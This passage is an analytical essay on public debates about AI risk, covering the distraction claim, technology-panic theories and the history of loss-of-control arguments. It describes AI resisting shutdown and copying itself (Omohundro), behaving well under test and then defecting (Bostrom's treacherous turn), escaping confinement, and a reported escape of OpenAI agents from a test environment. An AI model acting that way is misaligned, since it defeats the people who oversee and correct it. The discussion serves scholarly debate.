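Each study divided its participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read five about AI's immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

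Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. They realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

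The extinction headlines did frighten people about extinction. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction claim predicts that ratings of *immediate* harm should have fallen in the same group. These are the changes:

| Rating of immediate harm | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
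|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the 69 effects existed, three or four results would still fall below 0.05 by chance, on average.

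Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction claim predicts. Only the rise in Study 1, where people who had read about extinction became more worried about immediate harm, is clearly significant after the adjustment. The seventh change, a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly misses the usual threshold. The fall did not recur in Study 3, which was larger. The estimate there was +0.11, and the published P value implies a margin of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.42 among Americans is unlikely. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, so the effect could conceivably be real in Britain.

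Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people dismiss concerns about bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence about months of saturation coverage like that of autumn 2026. Hoes and Gilardi also did not measure effects on funding, political agendas or laws. A participant can rate both dangers 9 out of 10, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them, as does a foundation with a fixed budget.

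### Agendas, laws and money

The AI ethics paper *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments, too, have overemphasised catastrophic and existential risks. It cites Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the Hiroshima process, a set of talks on AI among the G7 countries. It says this emphasis has created a "visibility gap" between speculative risks and real harm.

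They reviewed 167 research papers and sorted the dangers into 14 categories, with bias and discrimination especially prominent. The review is good evidence of what researchers worry about. But they did not review summit agendas, laws or budgets in the same way, so they could not measure the gap between researchers' concerns and governments' priorities. Their claim about governments rests on their reading of a few prominent events.

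Swoboda and colleagues approach the question as philosophers. They reconstruct the distraction argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects, plus a second premise that these effects draw attention away from present harm. The supposed effects are:

- more hype and investment in AI;
- technology executives who dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves;
- companies that steer public discussion towards future risks;
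- politicians who concentrate on laws for future AI.

They find most of this unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but their examples are easy to check.

The best objection to the view that talk of extinction hides present harm concerns lawmaking. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

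Their reply about executives is less convincing now. They argued that the executives are prominent because they were already rich and powerful, and that many other people signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In September 2026 Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council about the dangers of AI. Wealth alone does not usually get a businessman that invitation, so the fear of losing control of AI probably helped. But Amodei is asking for binding laws, which doesn't fit the claim about self-regulation.

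Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving money. This doesn't quite answer the critics. If annual grants for work on bias rose from $10 million to $12 million while grants for work on extinction rose from $10 million to $40 million, the share going to work on bias would fall from a half to less than a quarter. Whether that work had lost anything would depend on where the extra $30 million would otherwise have gone, which can't be determined from the totals. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs.

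Tests have given little support to the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms, and the claim that it distracts institutions has hardly been tested. A researcher could code hearings, bills and grants from before and after the spring of 2023, when such talk became prominent, to see whether present harms received less attention afterward.

### Ethics and safety

The quarrel is often described as being between two camps, AI ethics and AI safety, where safety means trying to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. It became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Several ethics researchers, who also wanted to restrain the industry, attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative risks.

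Bristow and colleagues call this division a false binary. They argue that both groups support many of the same rules, believe that technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously, and worry that mistakes built into AI today will be hard to reverse. Opinions vary on many other questions, such as whether the most capable models should be open to everyone and whether AI companies hold too much power, and a person's view on extinction is a poor guide to their views on these. The political left and right each include people who worry about uncontrollable AI and people who don't.

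Their evidence consists mainly of published statements and examples, which can show that mixed views exist but not how common they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 26.8% of experts chose them, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). AI systems with dangerous capabilities tied with the loss of a shared sense of reality at 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5% on average, so the experts agreed to some extent, but no one or two fears dominated. These totals cannot show whether the same people chose both present and future dangers.

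The two groups also share some practical aims. Although Gebru has little reason to trust Amodei, both want the law to keep AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement is real. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. The two groups also have different values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to the people who are worst off now. Some ethics researchers would cooperate more readily if safety researchers admitted that talk of extinction benefits AI companies whether or not it is true. Safety researchers could admit this without giving up any step of their argument.

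## The view that this is another technology panic

David Sacks told a reporter in September 2026 that alarm about AI was "becoming a panic". His explanation was that people fear new technology because it is new, as an earlier generation feared the radio, and that they calm down once they are used to it. This explanation could hold even if nobody is lying or making money from the fear.

### What counts as a panic

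The British sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the standard account of moral panics in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how newspapers, police and courts reacted to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, in English seaside towns in 1964. In a moral panic, people come to see a person, group or event as a threat to society's values. The press stereotypes the threat; editors, bishops and politicians condemn it; and experts offer diagnoses and cures. The worry then fades, though it sometimes leaves new laws behind. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, add that the trigger is usually a minor incident and that the villains, Cohen's "folk devils", usually come from groups with little power.

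The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later proposed five criteria for recognising a moral panic:

- concern: people worry more than they did before;
- hostility: they are angry at whoever they hold responsible;
- consensus: many of them agree that the threat is real;
- disproportion: the worry is greater than the danger justifies;
- volatility: it flares up suddenly and often dies down just as fast.

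Polls and newspaper archives can show concern, hostility, consensus and volatility. To show disproportion, a researcher also has to know how big the danger was.

### Radio and Orben's cycle

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, and that many took them in "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Children who heard or watched more of these dramas were more nervous and fearful, had worse general health, and ate and slept less well. The comparison couldn't show that the dramas caused these problems, because anxious children may have chosen to hear or watch more of them.

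The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, starts from Preston's study. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940, so parents had little time to adjust. Orben thinks the same thing happens with each new medium, and compares researchers to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill forever. Her cycle has four stages:

1. Panic creation. A technology spreads, especially among the young, and people link it to some change in society that already worries them. They tend to assume that it affects everyone in the same way and that nobody can steer it.
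2. Political outsourcing. Politicians gain by looking tough on an industry and protective of children, but they leave scientists to find the answer.
3. Wheel reinvention. Scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they ask about addiction, violence and loneliness all over again.
4. No progress, then a new panic. The research is too slow to guide policy, and a newer technology arrives and restarts the cycle.

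Orben's own findings on digital technology suggest that such fears can be greatly exaggerated. According to Future, a magazine published by Marc Andreessen's investment firm, the association between digital technology and teenagers' well-being was tiny, about the same as that of eating potatoes.

But the fourth stage is a problem for anyone who uses the cycle to dismiss a fear. Orben writes that evidence did not calm people in any of her cases, from radio to social media, and that they moved on to something newer. People might also stop worrying about a real danger once they had grown used to it, so the end of a scare does not show that the fear was unfounded.

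### Comic books

Comic books are the best-documented case. In 1953 American publishers sold 6.5 of them per person in the country. The next year the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* that comics helped turn children into delinquents. The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised the book in the New York Times, and a Senate subcommittee held televised hearings.

Wertham's evidence came from children he and his colleagues had treated. Even if he had reported it honestly, it would have proved little. Market surveys found that more than 80% of American teenagers read comics, so a psychiatrist who saw 100 troubled teenagers should have expected more than 80 of them to read comics even if comics harmed nobody. He needed to compare comics readers with similar teenagers who did not read comics.

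Wertham did not report his evidence honestly either. Carol Tilley, a library scientist, compared his book with his case notes after his archive opened to researchers in 2010. The University of Illinois' *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.'d comic book industry* reports that Wertham split the words of one 15-year-old among what appear to be five different boys. He also blamed comics for a 13-year-old girl's truancy but left out her gang membership and her reading disability, and he had never met her.

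Not every expert at the time agreed with Wertham. The Child Study Association of America had seen some benefit in comics, according to University of Minnesota Libraries, but it took a harder line as the controversy grew. Publishers tried to protect themselves by adopting their own strict code. The code all but destroyed horror and crime comics, according to *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), an article from CBLDF, a group that defends comics against censorship, but youth violence remained a problem.

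Tilley's work discredits Wertham's evidence, though it doesn't prove that comics never harmed a child. The case shows how much a confident expert can achieve when nobody can check his data.

### Video games and "technopanics"

Adam Thierer's *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) applies Cohen's idea to technology policy. Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technology, especially when young people use it. He thinks technopanics are driven by "threat inflation", which he defines, following two political scientists, as an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify".

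One of Thierer's case studies is the fear that violent video games make children violent. Activists raise the alarm, some researchers stake their reputations on the claim, the media report the most frightening results, and politicians respond. Each group gives the others a reason to continue. He also draws on the "third-person effect", the tendency to believe that a message influences other people more than oneself; censors, for example, rarely say that the material has corrupted them.

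California banned the sale of violent video games to children in 2005. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 2011, citing earlier campaigns against radio dramas and comic books in its opinion. Later research only partly supported the games' critics. In 2020 the American Psychological Association found too little evidence that violent games cause violence, but it did find a small, reliable link with milder aggression such as yelling and pushing.

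Thierer worries about what governments do in response. He opposes the precautionary principle, which he describes as blocking an innovation until its developers prove it harmless, and prefers to let people experiment, adapt and recover from mistakes.

### The argument applied to AI

Thierer has since applied his theory to AI. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) call 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for technopanics about AI. Andreessen made the same case in his June 2023 essay on Baptists and bootleggers, where he recommended the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old newspaper stories about the dangers of novels, bicycles and other inventions. He conceded that worries can be justified even during a panic, since many technologies have had bad results.

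The psychologist Steven Pinker discusses both AI and the Y2K computer scare in a chapter on exaggerated threats in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thinks people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, two traits that happen to occur together in humans. He also finds it implausible that engineers would build a system brilliant enough to run the world but stupid enough to wreck it by misreading an instruction.

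Yann LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He compared trying to make superintelligent AI safe now to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet then, and engineers later made them extremely reliable.

These objections to the argument for existential risk don't depend on the history of panics over things like comics, and there are replies to them. A system might understand what people want and still pursue a different goal that its training gave it, so the danger doesn't require the misread instruction that Pinker describes. Jet engineers learned partly from crashes, which left survivors and others able to improve the design. LeCun's comparison assumes that people will be able to learn from AI failures in the same way, which step 4 of the argument disputes.

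Both sides also use psychology to explain their opponents' views. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers argue about AI risk, records two who attributed the fear to fiction and culture, one who blamed male status anxiety, and six who complained of complacency and denial.

### Where AI departs from the pattern

The hardest criterion to apply to AI is disproportion. A reader who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million will see the headlines of September 2026 as a panic, while a reader who puts it at one in ten may think people are too calm. They can agree about every headline, poll and speech and still disagree about whether to call the alarm a panic. That label depends on the risk estimate each reader started with, so it can't be evidence that the risk is small.

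Nobody can compare worlds with and without superintelligent AI, whereas researchers could at least compare children who read comics with children who didn't. Thierer's "disinterested analysis" would solve this problem, but there isn't one that both sides accept. Narrower accusations, such as that a campaigner invented a figure or a newspaper turned "could" into "will", are easier to prove because anyone can check them, as Tilley checked Wertham's work.

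The fears also differ in content. Orben's cases are mostly about children's health, morals and leisure, and the adults who worried about them seldom thought they were in danger themselves. Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with "our lives", including his own. Thierer extends his theory to adult concerns such as privacy and cybersecurity, so its definition doesn't exclude AI, but the third-person effect explains very little about people who expect to die along with everyone else.

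The people warning about AI also differ from those behind earlier scares. Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental costs, and LaCroix, a philosopher, accept that there is a moral panic about AI, but point out that its main promoters are the heads, chief scientists and investors of the leading companies. By contrast, when the comics publisher William Gaines testified to the Senate in 1954, he defended his product, saying that a cover showing a severed head was in good taste for a horror comic. Luccioni and LaCroix conclude that the AI companies' alarm is a form of marketing. That argument is about the companies' motives and relies little on Cohen's model.

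If fear of technology is a reflex, familiarity should reduce it. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a psychological study, found that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Critics of video games were mostly over 35, and many admitted they had never played one. Coxon and Evan Hubinger worked with AI systems daily, so unfamiliarity can't explain their fear. A defender of the panic theory could answer that alarm spreads as easily among colleagues as among parents. That is possible, but it is a theory about one professional circle, not about how the public reacts to new things.

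The argument from past panics may weaken some criticisms of AI's present harms more than it weakens warnings about extinction. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* notes that portable cameras, and later drones and wearable devices, set off "privacy panic cycles" before people accepted them, and suggests that some current ethical concerns about AI could fade in the same way.

Orben doesn't treat her cycle as a reason to relax. She thinks it is only a matter of time before somebody invents a seriously harmful technology, and she wants researchers to be able to spot it quickly. She also cites the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harm is obvious, society depends on it so much that control has become slow and expensive. She rejects strict precaution and instead recommends acting on incomplete evidence, watching the results and correcting the policy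 as they come in.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), makes a stronger argument for calm, without reference to panic. It argues that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which changed the world through people and institutions that had time to adapt. The paper presents this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI. It rejects the idea that AI is something like a separate species.

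Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects of AI to take decades. Their prediction depends on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. Narayanan's slides for a talk of the same title trace one example through four stages. Researchers develop large language models, companies turn them into programs that help people write code, individuals begin making simple apps, and eventually software becomes extremely personalised. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A hospital that buys an AI system, however capable, still has to test it, train its staff, change its routines and satisfy its regulators.

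Whether this is true does not depend on whether the people who fear AI are sincere, well informed or panicking. The right way to test it is with economic evidence, which looked favourable in May 2026, when American unemployment was below 5% and some jobs that had seemed easy to automate were still growing. The journalist Derek Thompson called the essay one of the best things he had read about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong.

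Kapoor and Narayanan replied to him that month in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay. They write that slow adoption supports their view of jobs but not their view of misuse, because a criminal does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before using it to cause harm. How dangerous misuse becomes depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how much society invests in resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them.

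They oppose "extraordinary" government action, especially rules that restrict companies because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burden people other than the wrongdoers, or bypass normal lawmaking. But they see voluntary testing of models before release as a mild precaution that could give defenders time to prepare, so they are closer to Dario Amodei on outside testing than their essay's title might suggest.

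*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, says the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and its author admits to wanting that too. The charge of panic similarly attributes worry about AI to emotion, and neither argument settles who is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is harder to defend on loss of control than on jobs. Their 2025 essay relies on ordinary engineering safeguards, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting their access to what a task requires. OpenAI's closed test environment was one such safeguard, and in July 2026 the company's agents got out of it. Luccioni and LaCroix regard the attack on Hugging Face as a corporate security failure that existing cybersecurity and product safety law could handle. The damage was nowhere near irreversible, which fits their reading.

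Resilience, like Thierer's preference for experiment, works when people can survive a mistake and learn from it. Slow adoption helps because it makes early mistakes likely to be small and local. But it protects least against a system that a company uses internally to build its next model, because the company can start using it without waiting for customers to buy it or hospitals to change their routines.

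## The view that the concern is older than the politics

People who take the warning about AI seriously say it is too old to have come from an election or a share sale. Others gave it decades before any AI company existed, and one person gave it before there were computers. This argument works only if the earlier warnings were the same as today's, so it matters what each person wrote.

### Samuel Butler's letter

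On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its author was Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the steamship in a few ages, much faster than any animal had evolved. People kept the machines that served them best, and he saw this as the equivalent of natural selection in animals. He concluded that "in the course of ages" people would find themselves "the inferior race".

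Butler predicted that people would permanently lose control to machines by growing dependent on them, as more people spent their lives tending them. He didn't predict extinction. He thought machines would need people to feed and repair them, and would treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs. He called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

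It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. The year before, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he had published an anonymous dialogue in the same newspaper between a defender and a critic of Darwin's theory. He later turned the letter into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machines. Some reviewers thought the chapters mocked Darwin. Butler denied it in the preface to the second edition and hinted that he had been showing how easily a writer can misuse an analogy. He told Darwin that his real target was an eighteenth-century theologian who had defended Christianity by analogy with nature.

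The oldest text in the series may therefore be partly a joke, and it doesn't count as expert testimony. It matters mainly because more serious authors took the idea from it.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science, raised the concern in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He said that once machines could learn from experience, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the passage. Turing referred his listeners to *Erewhon* for a picture of this outcome, but he gave his own reasons for expecting it, which were that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

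In another BBC talk that year, Turing compared the danger from machines with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake humanity, which nobody expects for millions of years. He said the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1947 he announced that he would do no more military research. His article in Science, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), argued against the comforting assumption that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course.

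His counterexample was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). It gave numerical weights to things such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, and chose the move with the highest total. It also went over past games and adjusted the weights to match the ones that had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had written the rules for learning but not the strategy that resulted.

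Wiener thought people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine did, but not necessarily in time. Even if they were able to stop the machine, they could notice the problem too late to prevent harm.

Wiener also worried about machines that do exactly what people ask. In "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs, a man with a magic charm wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener's equivalents were a bottle factory and a missile-control computer. The factory, programmed for maximum output, bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles. The computer, trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles, wins on points even though the country is lost. If people cannot interfere once a machine is running, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

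This is essentially the modern form of step 2 of the argument for existential risk, along with part of step 4. Step 3 is missing, because the machines in Wiener's examples don't resist correction. The harm comes from people correcting them too late. He came closer to step 3 when he compared machines with slaves, whose owners wanted them to be both clever and obedient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

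I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War, used the intelligence explosion argument described in step 1 to explain how machines might surpass people so quickly. Muehlhauser traces an early version of the argument to 1959. In the better-known 1965 version, Good called an "ultraintelligent" machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

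Good was in favour of building an ultraintelligent machine. His 1966 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He later changed his mind. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) quotes a 1998 note in which Good, by then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" in that sentence should be "extinction". He thought competition between countries would keep anyone from stopping. He had no product to sell by then, and he was contradicting his most famous paper.

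### Arthur Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, rejected Wiener's argument in a reply published in Science in September 1960, part of which appears in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, and it "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from the programmer's by rules the programmer had specified.

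Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for the business magazine Fortune, reports his reasoning more fully. Samuel argued that to make a machine behave intelligently, a person has to understand intelligence well enough to instruct the machine. Human understanding would have to grow along with the machine's abilities, so people would stay on top. He expected programs to rewrite their own rules and even design more powerful successors, which is most of Good's intelligence explosion, but he said no program could do this until somebody had shown it how.

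Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the human brain. He thought building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at an estimated 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But the article also gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10.5 billion at those prices, so this reassuring estimate was evidently exaggerated.

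Samuel's rebuttal is still the most useful of the early ones, because it identifies what people need in order to be safe, an understanding of machines that keeps up with what the machines can do. It was fair to assume they would have this for programs that people wrote line by line. His own checkers program was already a mild exception, since it beat him with a strategy he had not written. Today's AI systems learn nearly everything they do in training, and researchers often discover an ability before they can explain it.

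The accusation of alarmism is at least as old as this exchange. In draft comments for the editor of Wiener's collected works, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears "largely unjustified". He was right about the two decades in between. Computers had done a great deal of good by 1981, and no machine had taken control of anything important.

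Samuel's draft also contains a reason to doubt its conclusion. Samuel writes that Wiener was relaxed about computers in 1952 because he thought they would always be severely limited compared with the brain. Samuel acknowledged that by 1981 computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations, but he kept the relaxed conclusion even though Wiener's main reason for it no longer held.

Samuel, who offered reassurance in the 1960 dispute, was the only one in it with an employer to protect, since he worked for IBM, which sold computers. But he still held the same opinion in 1981, long after he had moved to Stanford University, so IBM's interests probably don't explain it.

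Wiener's worry about speed has since come true on a small scale. On 6 May 2010, fifty years after Science published his article, American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to each other faster than people could follow. Most prices recovered within the hour.

### From Vinge to Bostrom

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, told a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the "singularity". He quoted Good, and argued that a machine that thought much faster than its guards would escape any confinement. He also argued that laws against building one would fail, because every advance in automation is so valuable that a country which banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.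 Jacob Coxon made nearly the same complaint about companies when he resigned from Anthropic in 2026.

Bill Joy brought the worry to a much larger audience with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an article in Wired in April 2000. He was most afraid of things that copy themselves, such as intelligent robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines, because a single accident with one could keep spreading, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, but he wanted people to give up some lines of research altogether, which would hardly have helped his company.

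John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid answered Joy that year in "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists". They complained that he had projected technical trends forward and left out society, which shapes technology as much as technology shapes it. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable until protests slowed it. They also thought the supposedly intelligent software of the day was much less capable than its promoters claimed.

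This was a good criticism, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a related one today. But people protest a danger only if someone has told them about it, so Joy's article was part of the social response that Brown and Duguid were counting on. They showed that the future Joy described was avoidable, but he already believed that, since he had proposed a way to avoid it.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro introduced step 3 of the argument in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". He argued that, unless its designers took special care, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other computers and gather resources, because all of these would help it win. The reply to Yann LeCun's objection to step 3 originated in this paper.

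Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, began by wanting to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to do so. Within a few years he had decided that the likely result was disaster, and the institute began working on how to prevent it. In a 2008 chapter, he warned against judging AI by human psychology, and argued that a machine could destroy people without hating them if it could use the matter they are made of for something else.

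Most AI researchers were unconvinced. In 2008 the field's main society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on AI's long-term future. Its members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009 and reported that they were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely. But they also recommended more research on predicting and checking the behaviour of complex systems, which is roughly what safety researchers were asking for.

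In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these arguments together in *Superintelligence*. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily have good aims. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a weak system with the wrong goal might behave well because misbehaviour would get it corrected, and then stop once nobody could correct it. If so, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a system will behave well later, and people might miss the chances to intervene that critics of step 4 rely on.

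### The letters of 2015 and 2023

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun signed it, as did Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel.

The 2015 open letter on AI was easy to sign because it said only that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and didn't mention extinction. The research agenda that came with it listed loss of control as one subject among many. Yann LeCun could sign the letter and still call fears of AI threatening humanity ridiculous eight years later. His signature shows that the subject had become respectable to study, but it is weak evidence of how many researchers expected a catastrophe.

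The fear of AI is older than the leading AI companies, so they didn't invent it as marketing. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he helped to found OpenAI that December. Anthropic was founded in 2021. Some of the companies' founders gave the fear as a reason for starting them. This history doesn't rebut Serazio's milder point that a warning can double as a sales pitch, because a company can profit from an idea it didn't invent.

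The two public appeals of 2023 came from a wider group. The March letter asking for a six-month pause was signed by Musk, who spent heavily the next year to elect Donald Trump, and by Andrew Yang, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that May, as did Hinton, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Some of these people had a company or party to serve. The claim of disinterest is strongest for Turing, Wiener and Good in his later years, and weaker for more recent figures.

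Support from prominent American conservatives was easier to find in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the statement.

### What the signatories had in mind

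Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, got 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Their paper, *Why They're Worried*, was written for an MIT course and has not been peer reviewed.

Hardly any of these signatories had expected a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One person admitted they hadn't read all of it. They signed anyway because they thought AI was moving too fast. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public.

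A large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter. They talked about misinformation, lost jobs, power in the hands of a few companies, and criminals who clone a person's voice to fake a kidnapping. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the treatment of the low-paid workers who screen disturbing posts for technology companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried mostly about extinction. He argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

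The motives that Struckman and Kupiec report are neither partisan nor commercial, and several of the signatories distrusted the AI companies. But the pause letter does not prove that thousands of experts feared extinction. Struckman and Kupiec had only 37 contributions, most of them from people in universities, so their findings can't show how common each view was among the tens of thousands who signed. The statement of May 2023 is stronger evidence of concern about extinction, because its single sentence is about that risk and leaves a signatory little else to agree with.

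The interviews also bear on Samuel's argument that people can build only what they understand. Arvind Tiwary, one of the signatories, said the best systems "are engineered with trial and error and no theory". Alessandro Saffiotti, a Swedish professor who has worked on AI and robotics for more than thirty years, said researchers were building systems too complex for them to understand or control. If they are right, Samuel's reassurance depends on a condition that no longer holds.

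Andrew Barto is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by rewarding them for good results. After a career building such systems, he drew directly on Wiener when he told students that a system will find something that maximises the goal people gave it, and that they can't know beforehand what it will find. Wiener had made the point 63 years earlier with the story of the monkey's paw.

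### What the age of an idea can prove

The fear of losing control to machines is too old for Democrats to have invented it for the 2026 midterms, or for Anthropic to have invented it to sell shares. Politicians and companies may still have amplified it and decided which version most people heard.

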